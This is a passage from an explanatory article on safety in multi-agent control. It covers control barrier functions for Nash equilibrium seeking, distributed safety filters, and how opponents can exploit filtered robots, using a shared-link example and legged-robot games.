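Meng, Li and Pavel (2026), in *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions*, avoid shifting the equilibrium by limiting how the agents approach the constraint. A control barrier function typically measures the remaining safe room and limits how fast it may shrink. On the link, such a rule could let the total rise at a rate no greater than the unused capacity, so the total would rise more slowly as the link fills and never exceed the limit. Meng and colleagues prove that agents following their rules always satisfy the shared constraints and converge to an exact GNE. This guarantee requires every agent sharing the constraint to follow the rules.

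### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action that a planner proposes and changes it only when necessary to prevent a failure. In *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025), each agent's filter assumes the worst possible actions by the others. If one agent's filter can find an acceptable action, the safety condition holds for the whole group whatever the others do. The filter also protects against mismatched equilibria because it does not rely on a forecast of the others' actions. On the link, however, agent 1's filter would not let agent 1 take anything if agent 2 could take as much as 1.

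Other agents can exploit a filter that reacts to them. A driver who knows that an autonomous car will always brake in time can cut in front of it with little risk. In the two-car table, if car A's filter always makes it yield when B goes, B can go without penalty.

A filter added after the equilibrium solver can also change the action the solver chose, so the car no longer carries out its part of the equilibrium. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore train the filter first and then train the robot's strategy with the filter in place.

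They prove that if both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game restricted to safe strategies. A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. An action is safe if the robot can remain safe afterwards whatever its opponent does. If the result were false, some player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe strategy. The filter would leave that strategy unchanged, so the player could make the same gain in the filtered game, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

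Each robot's safe actions depend on the current situation, not on the opponent's next action, so the filters replace the shared collision constraint with private ones at every step. Mismatched strategies then cannot cause a collision, as long as both robots start from a situation in which each can stay safe. Similarly, each agent on the link could be given a fixed cap, such as 3/4 and 1/4. The agents could then never overload the link, but if agent 2 needed only 0.1 one day, agent 1 could not use the rest of agent 2's share.

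The theorem does not rule out that a player willing to act unsafely could exploit a filtered robot, and a trained filter only approximates a perfect one. Wu and colleagues tested their filter on four-legged robots that tried to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or was at fault in a collision. In simulation, their method had the highest win rate of the nine methods compared and was the least exploitable. They measured exploitability by the net win rate of the strongest opponent in the test, so an opponent trained specifically to beat the robot might do better. They also report that a real robot attacked and defended effectively against a human opponent whose tactics it had not seen in training.
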